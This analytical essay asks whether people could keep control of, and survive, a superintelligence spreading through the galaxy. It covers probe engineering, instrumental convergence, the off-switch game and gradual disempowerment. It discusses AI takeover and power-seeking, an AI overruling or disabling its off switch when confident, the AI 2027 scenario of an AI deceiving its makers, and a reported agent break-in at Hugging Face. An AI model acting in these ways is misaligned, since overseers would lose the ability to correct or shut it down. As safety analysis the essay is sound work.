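# Human control and human survival under an AI that spreads through the galaxy

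## What does it mean to keep control?

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms people at every intellectual and practical task. None exists, but philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether people could keep any say over one that began to spread from Earth to other stars, whether it would have a reason to keep them alive, and what lives they would lead. Much depends on the AI's aims. The answers also depend on the size of the human population, which arguments about survival often overlook. An AI with a galaxy's resources could keep ten billion people alive using a tiny fraction of them, but a population that never stopped growing would eventually need the whole galaxy.

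Self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find at their destination, would do the settling. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) assumes that the self-copying part might weigh 30 grams, including its AI. For power, the probes would build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light.

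Such probes could travel far, but most of the galaxies that astronomers can see are already beyond the reach of anything that leaves now, because the expansion of space is accelerating. The rest make up the reachable universe. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls it the "affectable universe" and gives it a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those now observable. These figures assume travel at the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, probes could reach a thousandth as much matter, which is still something like 20 million galaxies.

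### Five kinds of control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that researchers who warn of losing control of AI seldom define control. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) does define it, saying that system A controls system B if A can influence B to bring about the states of the world that A wants. Chin and colleagues instead define control in terms of people's goals. On their account, people are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the result was not inevitable anyway. It follows that people could lose control of an AI and still control much that they care about, such as the food supply. They could also lose control of the food supply because it was disrupted, without any AI having gained control of it. Any claim about control also has to specify who is in control and at what level, since the directors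 of one company might command an AI over which everyone else on Earth had no say.

People who argue about a spacefaring AI may have at least five arrangements in mind. The decision about what should happen to Tau Ceti, a star about twelve light years away, is enough to tell them apart.

The fullest kind of control is command, in which people keep giving orders and the AI keeps carrying them out. If one council on Earth asks for a telescope at Tau Ceti and a later council would rather have a city there, the AI builds a city. Command comes in degrees, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts a scheme for them from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, the AI follows orders literally, so an order to have nothing at Tau Ceti except a telescope might lead it to destroy the planets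 there. Under implicit control, it interprets the order with common sense, and under intention-based control, it works out what the speaker probably meant. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders and does what it believes people would approve of. Yampolskiy argues that safety and control conflict along this scale. The more latitude the AI has to reinterpret a foolish order, the less anyone can predict what it will do, and under delegated control people no longer command it.

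A veto gives people less control. The AI draws up the list of stars, and the council can strike out Tau Ceti but cannot put another star in its place. The veto requires what AI safety researchers call corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. The council must also understand the list. Uuk and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI systems and the decisions then grow too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The council would then still have its veto but be unable to judge when to use it.

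Authorship is control that people exercise once. For example, an AI's makers might write into its aims that it must leave a tenth of all stars alone, including Tau Ceti, and have no influence after that. A million years later, its probes still avoid Tau Ceti, though the makers' descendants would like to live there. Chin and colleagues require that whoever is in control can both set and reset goals. By that test, the makers had control briefly and their descendants never had it. The descendants live under lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions stay fixed for an extremely long time. Authorship can also fail in the opposite way, through value drift, a gradual change in the aims of an agent, its copies or its successors. Ord counts this among the dangers for any civilisation that lasts billions of years, since its original aims could give way to very different ones.

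Ownership is a narrower form of control. If a family trust owns Tau Ceti, the AI either leaves the star alone or offers to buy it, but the trust has no say over the next star. The trust doesn't need to have shaped the AI's overall aims, but the AI must have some reason to honour the trust's title.

Under bare protection, the AI deflects a comet that would have struck Earth and keeps the peace, but never asks people what it should do in other star systems such as Tau Ceti. People might live very well this way, but the arrangement fails Chin and colleagues' definition of control because the AI would have given them the same things whatever they wanted. Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), arguing that where a friendly superintelligence knows better than people what will keep them happy and safe, the AI is in control. He also argues that people may get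 a controlling AI or keep control themselves, but that neither option provides both control and safety. His argument is persuasive for the two extremes, bare protection and literal command. A veto or ownership of property lies between them, and whether either could last against a far more capable AI depends on that AI's aims and circumstances, not on how control is defined.

Not everyone agrees that full control is worth wanting. Chin and colleagues summarise the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that self-control is usually good, but control over others, as in slavery, is not. Some forms of control over AIs may therefore be bad too.

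All five arrangements look different if one authority stands above everything else. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency that allocates territory could decide who settles Tau Ceti and how many stars a growing population may have.

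A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, has a single agency at the top, whether or not people have any say in it. It could be a machine dictator, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligence whose goals its inhabitants or their representatives decide. A superintelligent singleton might even confine itself to guaranteeing security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. A government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent colonies exist within its reach, so an authority could lose the status by founding settlements that stop answering to it. Bostrom thinks the main attraction of a singleton is its ability to solve coordination problems, including a race to colonise space that would use up the resources everyone was racing for. The main danger is that a singleton that goes bad would take a whole civilisation with it.

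### Survival, power and the use of the galaxy

People can lose control of events and still survive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats the two questions separately. It defines an AI takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power held by Earth's civilisation. Misaligned AIs are those whose aims conflict with what their makers intended. The definition of takeover excludes cases in which AIs buy or trade for people's power and largely keep their side of the deals. That makes sense for a study of takeovers, but people who had sold all their power would be in much the same position afterwards. The broader term "disempowerment" means that people lose the ability to decide the course of events, whether or not they survive.

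Many estimates combine human death and disempowerment into one number. The essay *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. That number doesn't show how likely people are to die. The essay also says that most of the value at stake would be lost in ways other than extinction, so it also matters how everything beyond Earth is used. An AI could spare every living person and still take nearly all of humanity's possible future by using twenty billion galaxies for something no person would care about.

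The futures below are invented, and they show how far survival, power and the use of the galaxy can come apart.

| Imagined future | Do people survive? | Do they decide anything? | Does the use of the galaxy match their wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI takes Earth apart for raw material | No | No | No |
| The AI keeps people in a reserve on Earth and ignores their opinions | Yes | No | No |
| People govern Earth; the AI uses the other stars for its own ends | Yes | Yes, on Earth | No |
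| A guardian AI takes no orders but fills the galaxy with what people hoped for | Yes | No | Yes |
| The makers set the AI's aims; humanity later dies out and the probes carry on | No | No longer | Yes, the makers' wishes |
| People command the AI throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The people who govern Earth in the third row might be content if Earth is all they want. But if they want to have large families, and want their descendants to do the same for ever, Earth will be too small within a few centuries, and the same arrangement will confine them.

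What counts as survival is also unclear. Redwood Research counts people as alive if they consented to uploading, in which their brains are scanned and their minds are run as software. It does not count it as extinction if people make an informed choice to stop existing when they could have gone on, or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. On these definitions, the humanity that dies out in the fifth row might not count as extinct, depending on whether people chose that outcome.

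### Three kinds of AI

An AI that is indifferent to people gives no weight to whether they live or die. It would still pursue instrumental goals, such as energy or safety, because they help it achieve other aims. People might get in the way of these goals or occasionally be useful for them.

An AI's slight concern for people would help them only if the AI were willing to give up some resources for their sake. One AI might set aside a billionth of everything it owns for human beings, while another might prefer that people live but always choose to use the resources for something else. Redwood Research thinks that keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach, so the first kind of concern might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would arise. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to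 their book, argues that an AI with some humanlike values is quite different from an AI that gives all human values a low weight, and that people would get something only from an AI that cared about them in "precisely the right way". An AI that did care in this way might still be misaligned and might still have taken over. It could care whether people live without caring about their opinions.

An AI that serves people may aim mainly to do what they wish or to do what is good for them. Uuk and colleagues hold that a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the objectives its developers intend, will remain controllable, while Yampolskiy holds that a friendly superintelligence is itself in control. Both can be right, because control depends on which aim the developers choose. If they intend the AI to do as people tell it, alignment leaves people in command, but an AI intended to make people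 safe and happy may overrule them whenever it knows better. It also matters whom the AI serves, since one that faithfully served a single government could leave everybody else as powerless as an indifferent AI would.

No existing system has the abilities that the argument supposes for any of these kinds of AI. The evidence comes mostly from physics, argument and analogy, which deserve different amounts of trust. Physical limits apply to an AI whatever its goals. Ord's figures would need revision only if the standard model of cosmic expansion turned out to be wrong, which he accepts is possible. Armstrong and Sandberg use what they call exploratory engineering, asking what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build. They admit that it is far easier to show that such machines are possible than to estimate when, how or whether anyone will build them.

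We have only arguments about what a superintelligence would aim for, with some help from experiments on much weaker systems. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 such studies, on AIs available up to mid-2025, for signs of eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control. They judge loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious flaws, and they give no probability. The two studies they found on whether an AI can copy itself without help gave conflicting results, and being able to copy software is in any case far from being able to mine an asteroid with a spacecraft. The assessment doesn't cover newer systems, and they say it does not refute theoretical arguments about more capable ones. They also exclude delegated control and passive loss of control, so the grades don't apply if humanity willingly hands over its decisions.

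Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. This analogy is the weakest support for expecting a singleton across the galaxy, because it draws on the history of one species on one planet, where the most distant province was never more than a few years' journey away.

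## Could an AI spread through the galaxy, and why would it?

Known physics seems to permit an AI to spread through the galaxy. The fullest case is still *Eternity in six hours*, in which Armstrong and Sandberg consider a harder problem, whether a civilisation with one star could send probes to every other galaxy within reach. They assume first that people will eventually manage whatever nature has managed. Nature has produced brains and acorns, so they expect some form of AI and self-replicating machine within a few thousand years. They also assume that machines can take over any task people can perform, which would be true by definition of a superintelligence. The size of the project is then not much of an obstacle, because machines can keep building more machines as long as they have energy and material.

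### From Mercury to the other galaxies

The plan starts with Mercury, which is close to the Sun and about 70 per cent metal. Machines take the planet apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, made mostly of huge mirrors that concentrate sunlight on engines or solar cells. If half of Mercury's mass were made into iron mirrors surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance, the mirrors would be half a millimetre thick, which is thicker than necessary.

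Armstrong and Sandberg assume the plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, half of the material is fit for collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. Lifting a kilogram clear of Mercury takes about nine megajoules. At those rates, the first square kilometre would lift enough in five years to make nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. These beam their power back to the mines, and each later round multiplies the area by a similar factor, so six rounds use up the planet. The paper's own calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

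Errors in the details matter relatively little. For example, halving the growth in each round would add less than one extra round. But the plan depends on completing the feedback loop, which Armstrong (2018), in *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, calls the main assumption, because even an inefficient process would finish with feedback, while nobody could dismantle a planet in a reasonable time without it.

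The replicator's mass of 30 grams is a choice from an enormous range. The upper bound, 500 tonnes, comes from a self-replicating probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very cautious assumptions. It would take 500 years to copy itself. The lower bound comes from a design for a molecular assembler that would weigh less than a bacterium, though nobody knows how to build one. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn, which weighs about a gram, is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. The data for the AI and its blueprints would add only a few grams if engineers could store it as densely as DNA does.

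The probes carry no fuel for the launch. Coilguns, which push a projectile along with a series of electromagnets, would fire them from the Solar System. The probes use rockets only to brake, but braking is expensive because a rocket also has to slow down the fuel it has not yet burned. Dust is the other danger. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would strike with the energy of a grenade, so the plan allows forty probes for each galaxy at that speed and two at lower speeds. The three versions that Armstrong and Sandberg work out are these:

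| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for braking | Launch mass with a 30 g replicator | Galaxies within reach | Solar output needed, 30 g replicator | Solar output needed, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes | 4,390 years |

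These totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion galaxies because they include only bright galaxies and because the probes fly slower than light. The six hours in the paper's title refer to the longest of the three launches with the light replicator. During those hours, the swarm captures all of the Sun's output and turns a third of it into power. The launchers waste half of that power, so a sixth of the Sun's output becomes the probes' kinetic energy.

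The time needed to spread through the Milky Way alone depends on how the probes travel. For slow travel, Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1981 model of population growth and diffusion by William Newman and Carl Sagan, in which ships moving far below the speed of light take between 50 million and a billion years to settle the galaxy's disc. Armstrong and Sandberg's own method is to launch probes at almost every star at once, so two or three generations of replicators are enough and nearly all the time is spent travelling. The far edge of the disc is roughly 76,000 light years from Earth, which probes would cover in about 150,000 years at half the speed of light, or 760,000 years at a tenth of it. Even the longest of these estimates is only a tenth of the galaxy's age.

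### Where the engineering is weak

Exploratory engineering has to find only one physically possible way to build a Dyson swarm, even if nobody would ever build one that way. Armstrong himself now thinks large asteroids are a likelier source of material than Mercury. But the method cannot show that a 30-gram machine could make all its own parts from asteroid rock. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg told Muehlhauser that such machines still needed better designs, since the classic study, NASA's plan for a lunar factory, was "ancient by now".

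He also said critics should focus on the efficiency of the rockets and the weight of the payload. At launch, the fusion probe weighs about 450,000 times as much as the replicator it delivers. If its exhaust were half as fast, that ratio would be squared, and each 30-gram replicator would need a probe of about six million tonnes. The launch would then take nearly three centuries instead of six hours. That is still very short on a cosmic scale, but heavy replicators leave much less room for error. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that with the 500-tonne replicator, a fusion engine 45 per cent less efficient would stretch the launch to a billion years. A magnetic sail, a superconducting loop that drags against the thin gas between the stars, might get round the problem by slowing a probe from 99 per cent of light speed in about two centuries without any fuel.

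Dust is a bigger problem for probes travelling inside the galaxy than outside it. In the same interview, Sandberg estimated that dust may be a few million times denser inside, so an unshielded probe would travel on average only about a thousand parsecs, or 3,300 light years, before a fatal collision. The number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with distance, and the AI would have to launch about ten billion to get one to the far edge in a single flight. It could reduce the losses by sending probes above the plane of the galaxy, where there is less dust, by flying them more slowly, or by shielding them. Sandberg thought shielding was feasible, but based this only on an informal, unpublished analysis. The AI could also cross the galaxy in about two dozen hops. The stops would add little time, but each would add a generation of replicators, and the paper's suggestion that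 a civilisation could keep its colonies to a common purpose depended on having very few generations.

A more basic objection to the 31-year estimate for Mercury is that *Eternity in six hours* accounts for the energy that reaches the planet but not for getting rid of the heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an undated blog post, calculates that if the Sun's full output went to Mercury and turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin. If half of the energy lifted rock and the other half became heat, the lifting would take about 53 years with machinery running at 4,000 kelvin, about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin, and more than 13,000 years if the machinery had to stay below 1,000 kelvin. If only a tenth of the energy lifted rock, as the original paper assumes, the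 work could take several times longer.

This objection is sound, but it casts more doubt on the timetable than on the plan. The swarm's mirrors could be much thinner than half a millimetre. Armstrong and Sandberg thought the most likely design was a film of iron a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which would weigh about a seventh as much as the asteroid belt, not counting struts and engines. Small bodies also shed heat more easily than a planet and take far less energy to pull apart.

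Dismantling a star takes far more energy than dismantling a planet. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes. Doing the same to the Sun would take roughly 20 million years of its output, though heat already inside it would supply part of that. An AI might speed this up by fusing the hydrogen it removed, but it would then have to get rid of much more waste heat. An AI can settle the galaxy without dismantling stars, since it only has to collect their light.

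The AI does have to maintain its collectors. Project Dyson (2026) reports a finding by the astronomer Brian Lacki that most swarms, if not maintained, would destroy themselves through collisions within a few million years. That is more than enough time for a launch lasting hours or centuries, but an AI with longer plans would have to keep something at each settled star permanently to maintain the swarm.

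### Why different aims might lead to the same behaviour

Armstrong and Sandberg offer several reasons to spread through the galaxy and beyond, most of which concern rivalry. One group may want to settle the universe, another may want to escape from the first, and a government may send out "police probes" to stop both. A civilisation may also spread to survive a disaster at home or to prevent aliens from taking the galaxies first. They add that anyone who expects no expansion must assume that every group able to expand would be reluctant to do so. An AI that had become a singleton would have no rival groups unless its own distant copies became rivals, but disasters and aliens could still give it reasons to spread.

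A more general argument starts from instrumental goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any highly capable AI would share a few of them: preserving itself, keeping its aims from being altered, and gathering resources. Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with a wide range of final aims will probably pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, an AI that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to make paperclips could both use the resources of another star. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) compares this to playing chess against a far stronger program, where you can predict that the program will win even though you can't predict its next move.

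They turned the argument into a small mathematical model. The universe consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the AI chooses an action for each region. An action may use up resources or produce them, and whatever it produces goes into a common pool that the AI can spend anywhere. The AI's total score is the sum of its scores for the final state of each region:

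U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

An AI is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. Suppose people live in such a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the AI can take more resources out of the region than it puts in, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan involves taking them. They also show that if the AI cares a little about the region, and could lose at most Δ by changing it, it will still take the resources whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ. The same model covers space travel, by treating some regions as ones the AI cannot affect until it has spent the resources needed to reach them. It will make the trip if what it finds there is worth more than what it spends.

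### A galaxy of twelve bits

A toy case makes the reasoning easier to check. It adapts the "Bit Universe" from the same paper so that travel takes energy. There are three regions of four bits each. The AI can burn any bit to gain one unit of energy, which permanently ruins the bit, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its workshop and a distant star both start as 0000, and reaching the star takes two units. The AI scores one point for every 1 in either place. People live in the third region, which they have arranged as 1010 and want to keep that way. The AI gives no weight to anything there.

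If the AI stays at home and leaves people alone, it burns two bits of its workshop and turns the other two into 1s, for two points. If it travels, it burns two workshop bits to power the trip, which leaves six 0s across the workshop and the destination. It then burns three of them and turns the other three into 1s, for three points. In either case, burning the people's region would supply four more units of energy.

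| | Leaves the people's region alone | Burns the people's region |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 2 points | 4 points |
| Travels to the star | 3 points | 5 points |

Traveling raises the AI's score whether or not it spares anyone, and burning the people's region adds two points whether or not it travels. If the AI valued leaving the region untouched at one point, it would still burn it, but at three points it would leave it alone. Now suppose there are a thousand such stars instead of one. The AI scores 1,004 points if it burns the people's region and 1,002 if it doesn't. Sparing the region now gives up a tiny share of the total, but an AI that cares only about its score will still burn it.

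Giving the AI the wrong goal for the people's region would not help much either. If it also scored a point for every 1 there, it would convert or burn nearly all the 0s, destroying the people's 1010 pattern.

The theorems are valid, so any dispute has to be about their assumptions. They assume that the AI maximises a fixed score, in effect knows everything relevant about its world, and has no powerful competitors. They also assume that only the final state counts, so the AI does not mind how long it waits. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to such results and takes this model as one of his two main cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves say that the model is poorly suited to working out when an AI with limited abilities would start to behave this way. Changing the AI's aims is a good way to test how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions.

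### Aims that are satiable, local or impatient

Suppose first that the AI's aim is satiable, meaning it can be fully met. An AI that wanted only two points in the toy galaxy could get them in its own workshop. It would not need to travel or touch the people's region, but it would have no reason to avoid doing so, because all four plans satisfy its aim equally well. Some minor convenience might determine which plan it chose.

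An AI with a satiable aim may still have reason to keep expanding, because its plans can fail. Imagine an AI that wants just one telescope to exist, where a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of destroying any given site. A second telescope at another star cuts the risk of losing everything to one in ten thousand. The tenth lowers it by only about one in a billion billion. If the AI is trying to make success as likely as possible, it always has some reason to build another. If it is content with a good enough chance, or is even slightly reluctant to use more material, it stops early. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed agents that settle for good enough, accepting any plan that passes some threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that such agents might not be safe, since one sure way to pass the threshold is to build another AI without that restraint.

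Yudkowsky's reply to hopes of this kind is that some AI will still "go hard". This argument is stronger if many AIs are free to act, because one AI with unlimited aims among a thousand modest ones could claim every star the others left alone. It also applies to a single AI with many aims, if just one of them has no limit. The argument is weaker if the first AI to gain control has modest aims and can stop the rest. But even that AI might want to occupy the galaxy with its own probes, without using it for much, since the surest way to keep rivals from a star is to be there already.

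A local aim concerns a single place, such as the Solar System. In the regional model, every other star is then a region to which the AI is indifferent, and so a source of supplies. Bringing a load home at a tenth of the speed of light takes energy equal to about 0.5 per cent of the load's mass, while the fusion reaction that Armstrong and Sandberg use for their rockets releases less than 0.4 per cent of the mass of its fuel. At that speed, the AI would lose energy on every shipment. At a hundredth of the speed of light, it would gain energy, but a load from Tau Ceti would take 1,200 years to arrive. An AI with local aims would therefore have little use for other stars as supplies unless it was patient, though it might still want guards there.

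How far an AI would spread also depends on how patient it is. Suppose it values each year's results 1 per cent less than those of the year before. A result 150,000 years away, on the far side of the galaxy, is then worth practically nothing to it, and even all the stars in the galaxy could not make up for the delay. A swarm that it could finish in 31 years keeps about 73 per cent of its value. This AI would leave most of the galaxy alone and start on the Solar System at once, which would be the worst arrangement for people on Earth. If its discount were 0.01 per cent a year, the galaxy's 250 billion stars would still be worth as much as tens of thousands of stars available today, even if it had to wait 150,000 years for all of them, so it would spread. *Cosmic-scale instrumental convergence* argues that an AI patient enough to keep its aims for billions of years would treat the Sun's hydrogen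 as a corporation treats an oil reserve, managing it for the longest return.

### Would an AI seek power by default?

Some philosophers doubt the general argument. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count power among them. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows him in distinguishing the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of aims from the claim that superintelligent agents will therefore seek it. Gallow also warns against making the first claim true by definition. If "power" means the ability to get what you want at no cost, then everybody has a use for it, but nothing interesting follows.

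Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend the part of the idea that is right. He imagines an agent whose aims are unknown to us, so that it is equally likely to prefer any outcome, and defines power as the range of outcomes, or of chances of outcomes, that the agent can bring about. Suppose an AI must choose between a position that lets it bring about A or B and a wider one that lets it bring about A, B or C. If it has no ties in its preferences, there is a one in three chance that it likes C best and must take the wider position. Otherwise it has no preference between the positions, and we can suppose that it tosses a coin. Overall, it takes the wider position two times in three, so it tends to choose more power but does not always do so.

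The tendency becomes nearly certain if the wider position improves the AI's prospects whatever it wants. Tarsney suggests that energy, money and computing power might do this, and shows that an agent would accept at least some small risk to get them. A Dyson swarm looks like a good example. He also admits that real choices are rarely this simple, because most actions open some possibilities and close off others, and he proves that many options cannot be ranked by power unless we know what the agent wants. Expansion may be one of these options. A probe that settles a distant star gives the AI more material, but it also creates something that might drift from the AI's aims and come back as a rival. Whether that counts as more power depends on how well the AI can trust its own copies.

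Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An AI that already controlled the Solar System and faced an empty galaxy would come close to that description. So his argument gives more support to the claim that such an AI would expand than to the claim that an AI would try to take control in the first place.

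The latest objection points in the same direction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that defenders of the thesis usually establish only that power would make an agent's aims easier to achieve. That doesn't show what the agent will do, because agents have several aims and won't always sacrifice the others to one of them. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that the AI cared so little about the consequences that it would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to get what it wanted. This is a good objection to the claim that an AI would take Earth, but a much weaker one to the claim that it would spread to places like Tau Ceti, where, as far as anyone knows, there is nobody to disempower. An AI with some regard for people might hesitate to take their planet and still be willing to take the other 250 billion stars.

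## Would people still be in charge when the expansion began?

Whoever controls the launchers decides what the probes are for, because the builders set a probe's aims and limits before it leaves. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes preventing anarchy among the stars by putting rules into every probe at the start. The launchers would also be weapons. One of the 35-tonne probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, moving at half the speed of light, would have more kinetic energy than an explosion of 100,000 megatons of TNT. Anyone who ruled the Solar System would be unlikely to let others control such machines, so people will have a say over the first probes only if they still hold authority on Earth when the launchers are ready.

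People could have lost control in three ways by the time the expansion began. AIs might have seized it, people might have lost it gradually as AIs took over the work of the economy and the state, or people might have handed it over on purpose.

### Losing authority to a takeover

A takeover could begin with an AI that people trusted. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, an AI named Agent-4 earns the trust of the company that made it. It uses that trust to deploy a successor, Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's aims. A reader's comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* points out that this depends on nobody at the company being able to tell from the process that produced Agent-5 that Agent-4 was misaligned.

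Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn against people. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that one of his main reasons is that failures can stay hidden. An AI that knows its aims differ from its makers' may behave well until it no longer needs to. Rodriguez asked why developers couldn't just fix each problem as it appeared, as OpenAI would presumably do after "the Hugging Face incident". Kokotajlo answered that developers have no quick and reliable way to detect all the potentially catastrophic failures.

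In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, because a superintelligence might have better aims than these agents, or might have worse ones and conceal them. If Kokotajlo is right about hidden failures, a year without incidents would be equally weak evidence.

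### Would an AI let people switch it off?

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position by turning off the power at strategic moments. This is difficult because self-preservation is an instrumental goal for almost any AI. Even an AI sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it has been turned off.

A corrigible AI would leave its off switch alone. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a way to adjust an AI's aims so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. They tried to do this by making the AI indifferent to the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues report that this produces, at best, an AI with no preference between disabling its switch and switching itself off. That safety is fragile, because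 any small convenience could lead the AI to disable the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose giving the AI a positive reason to accept correction. In their game between one human and one AI, the AI wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is, and the human can't write it all down. The AI has an action in mind and moves first. It can act without consulting the human, announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

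Suppose the action is to build a city at Tau Ceti. The AI assigns a probability of 0.6 to the city being worth +10 to people and 0.4 to it being worth −10.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Waiting for a perfectly informed human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth four points more because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the AI than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the switch went off at random, it would carry no information about the action, and the AI would gain nothing by leaving it exposed.

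The four-point advantage of waiting shrinks if the AI is more certain that the action is good or the human is less reliable. Let *p* be the probability that the action is good, and let *e* be the chance that the human chooses wrongly, by stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Acting at once is then worth 20*p* − 10, and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*.

| AI's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, human never errs | Waiting, human errs 5% of the time | Waiting, human errs 20% of the time | Waiting, human tosses a coin |
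|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 4.9 |

As long as the AI thinks the action is more likely good than bad, it does better to wait only if the human's error rate, *e*, is lower than the AI's own estimated chance of being wrong, 1 − *p*. An AI trying to benefit a human council would therefore overrule it if the AI was 99 per cent sure about Tau Ceti and the council was wrong in 2 per cent of its decisions.

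It isn't always wrong for an AI to overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. But a superintelligence might have equally good grounds for refusing to let any human switch it off.

Designers could try to keep the AI in doubt about what people want, but doubt can also make it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how an AI that is too sure of what people want, and knows that they make mistakes, has less reason to let them intervene, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and gets little done. In the original off-switch paper's simulations, the loss of value was greater when the AI had more actions to choose from, and an AI planning to settle a galaxy would have a great many.

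The game also covers just one decision, and the human's choice is the AI's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. A superintelligence would have other sources, including what people have written. The argument also gives no reason for restraint to an AI that is indifferent to people, because such an AI isn't trying to find out what they want. It works best for an AI that means well and still has a lot to learn, so it is more useful for the years before a superintelligence than after.

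### Becoming unnecessary

People could lose authority even if every AI obeyed its instructions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. They think the second reason may matter more, but is hard to notice because these systems have always needed people.

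Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AIs do the work better and more cheaply, a firm that insists on human staff or close human oversight loses business to a firm that doesn't. Most income then no longer goes to workers, and what the economy produces depends less and less on what workers would buy.

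States have made concessions to people because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments funded by oil tend to answer less to their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would be in a similar position, except that its forces could not refuse an order or join a revolt. In culture, the damage that harmful ideas do to the people who hold them has usually limited those ideas. That limit weakens if AIs can keep an idea going without human believers.

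A healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one, because the remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the state pays everybody an income to replace lost wages, citizens no longer support the state with their taxes and depend on it to live. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend those profits on lobbying against limits on doing so.

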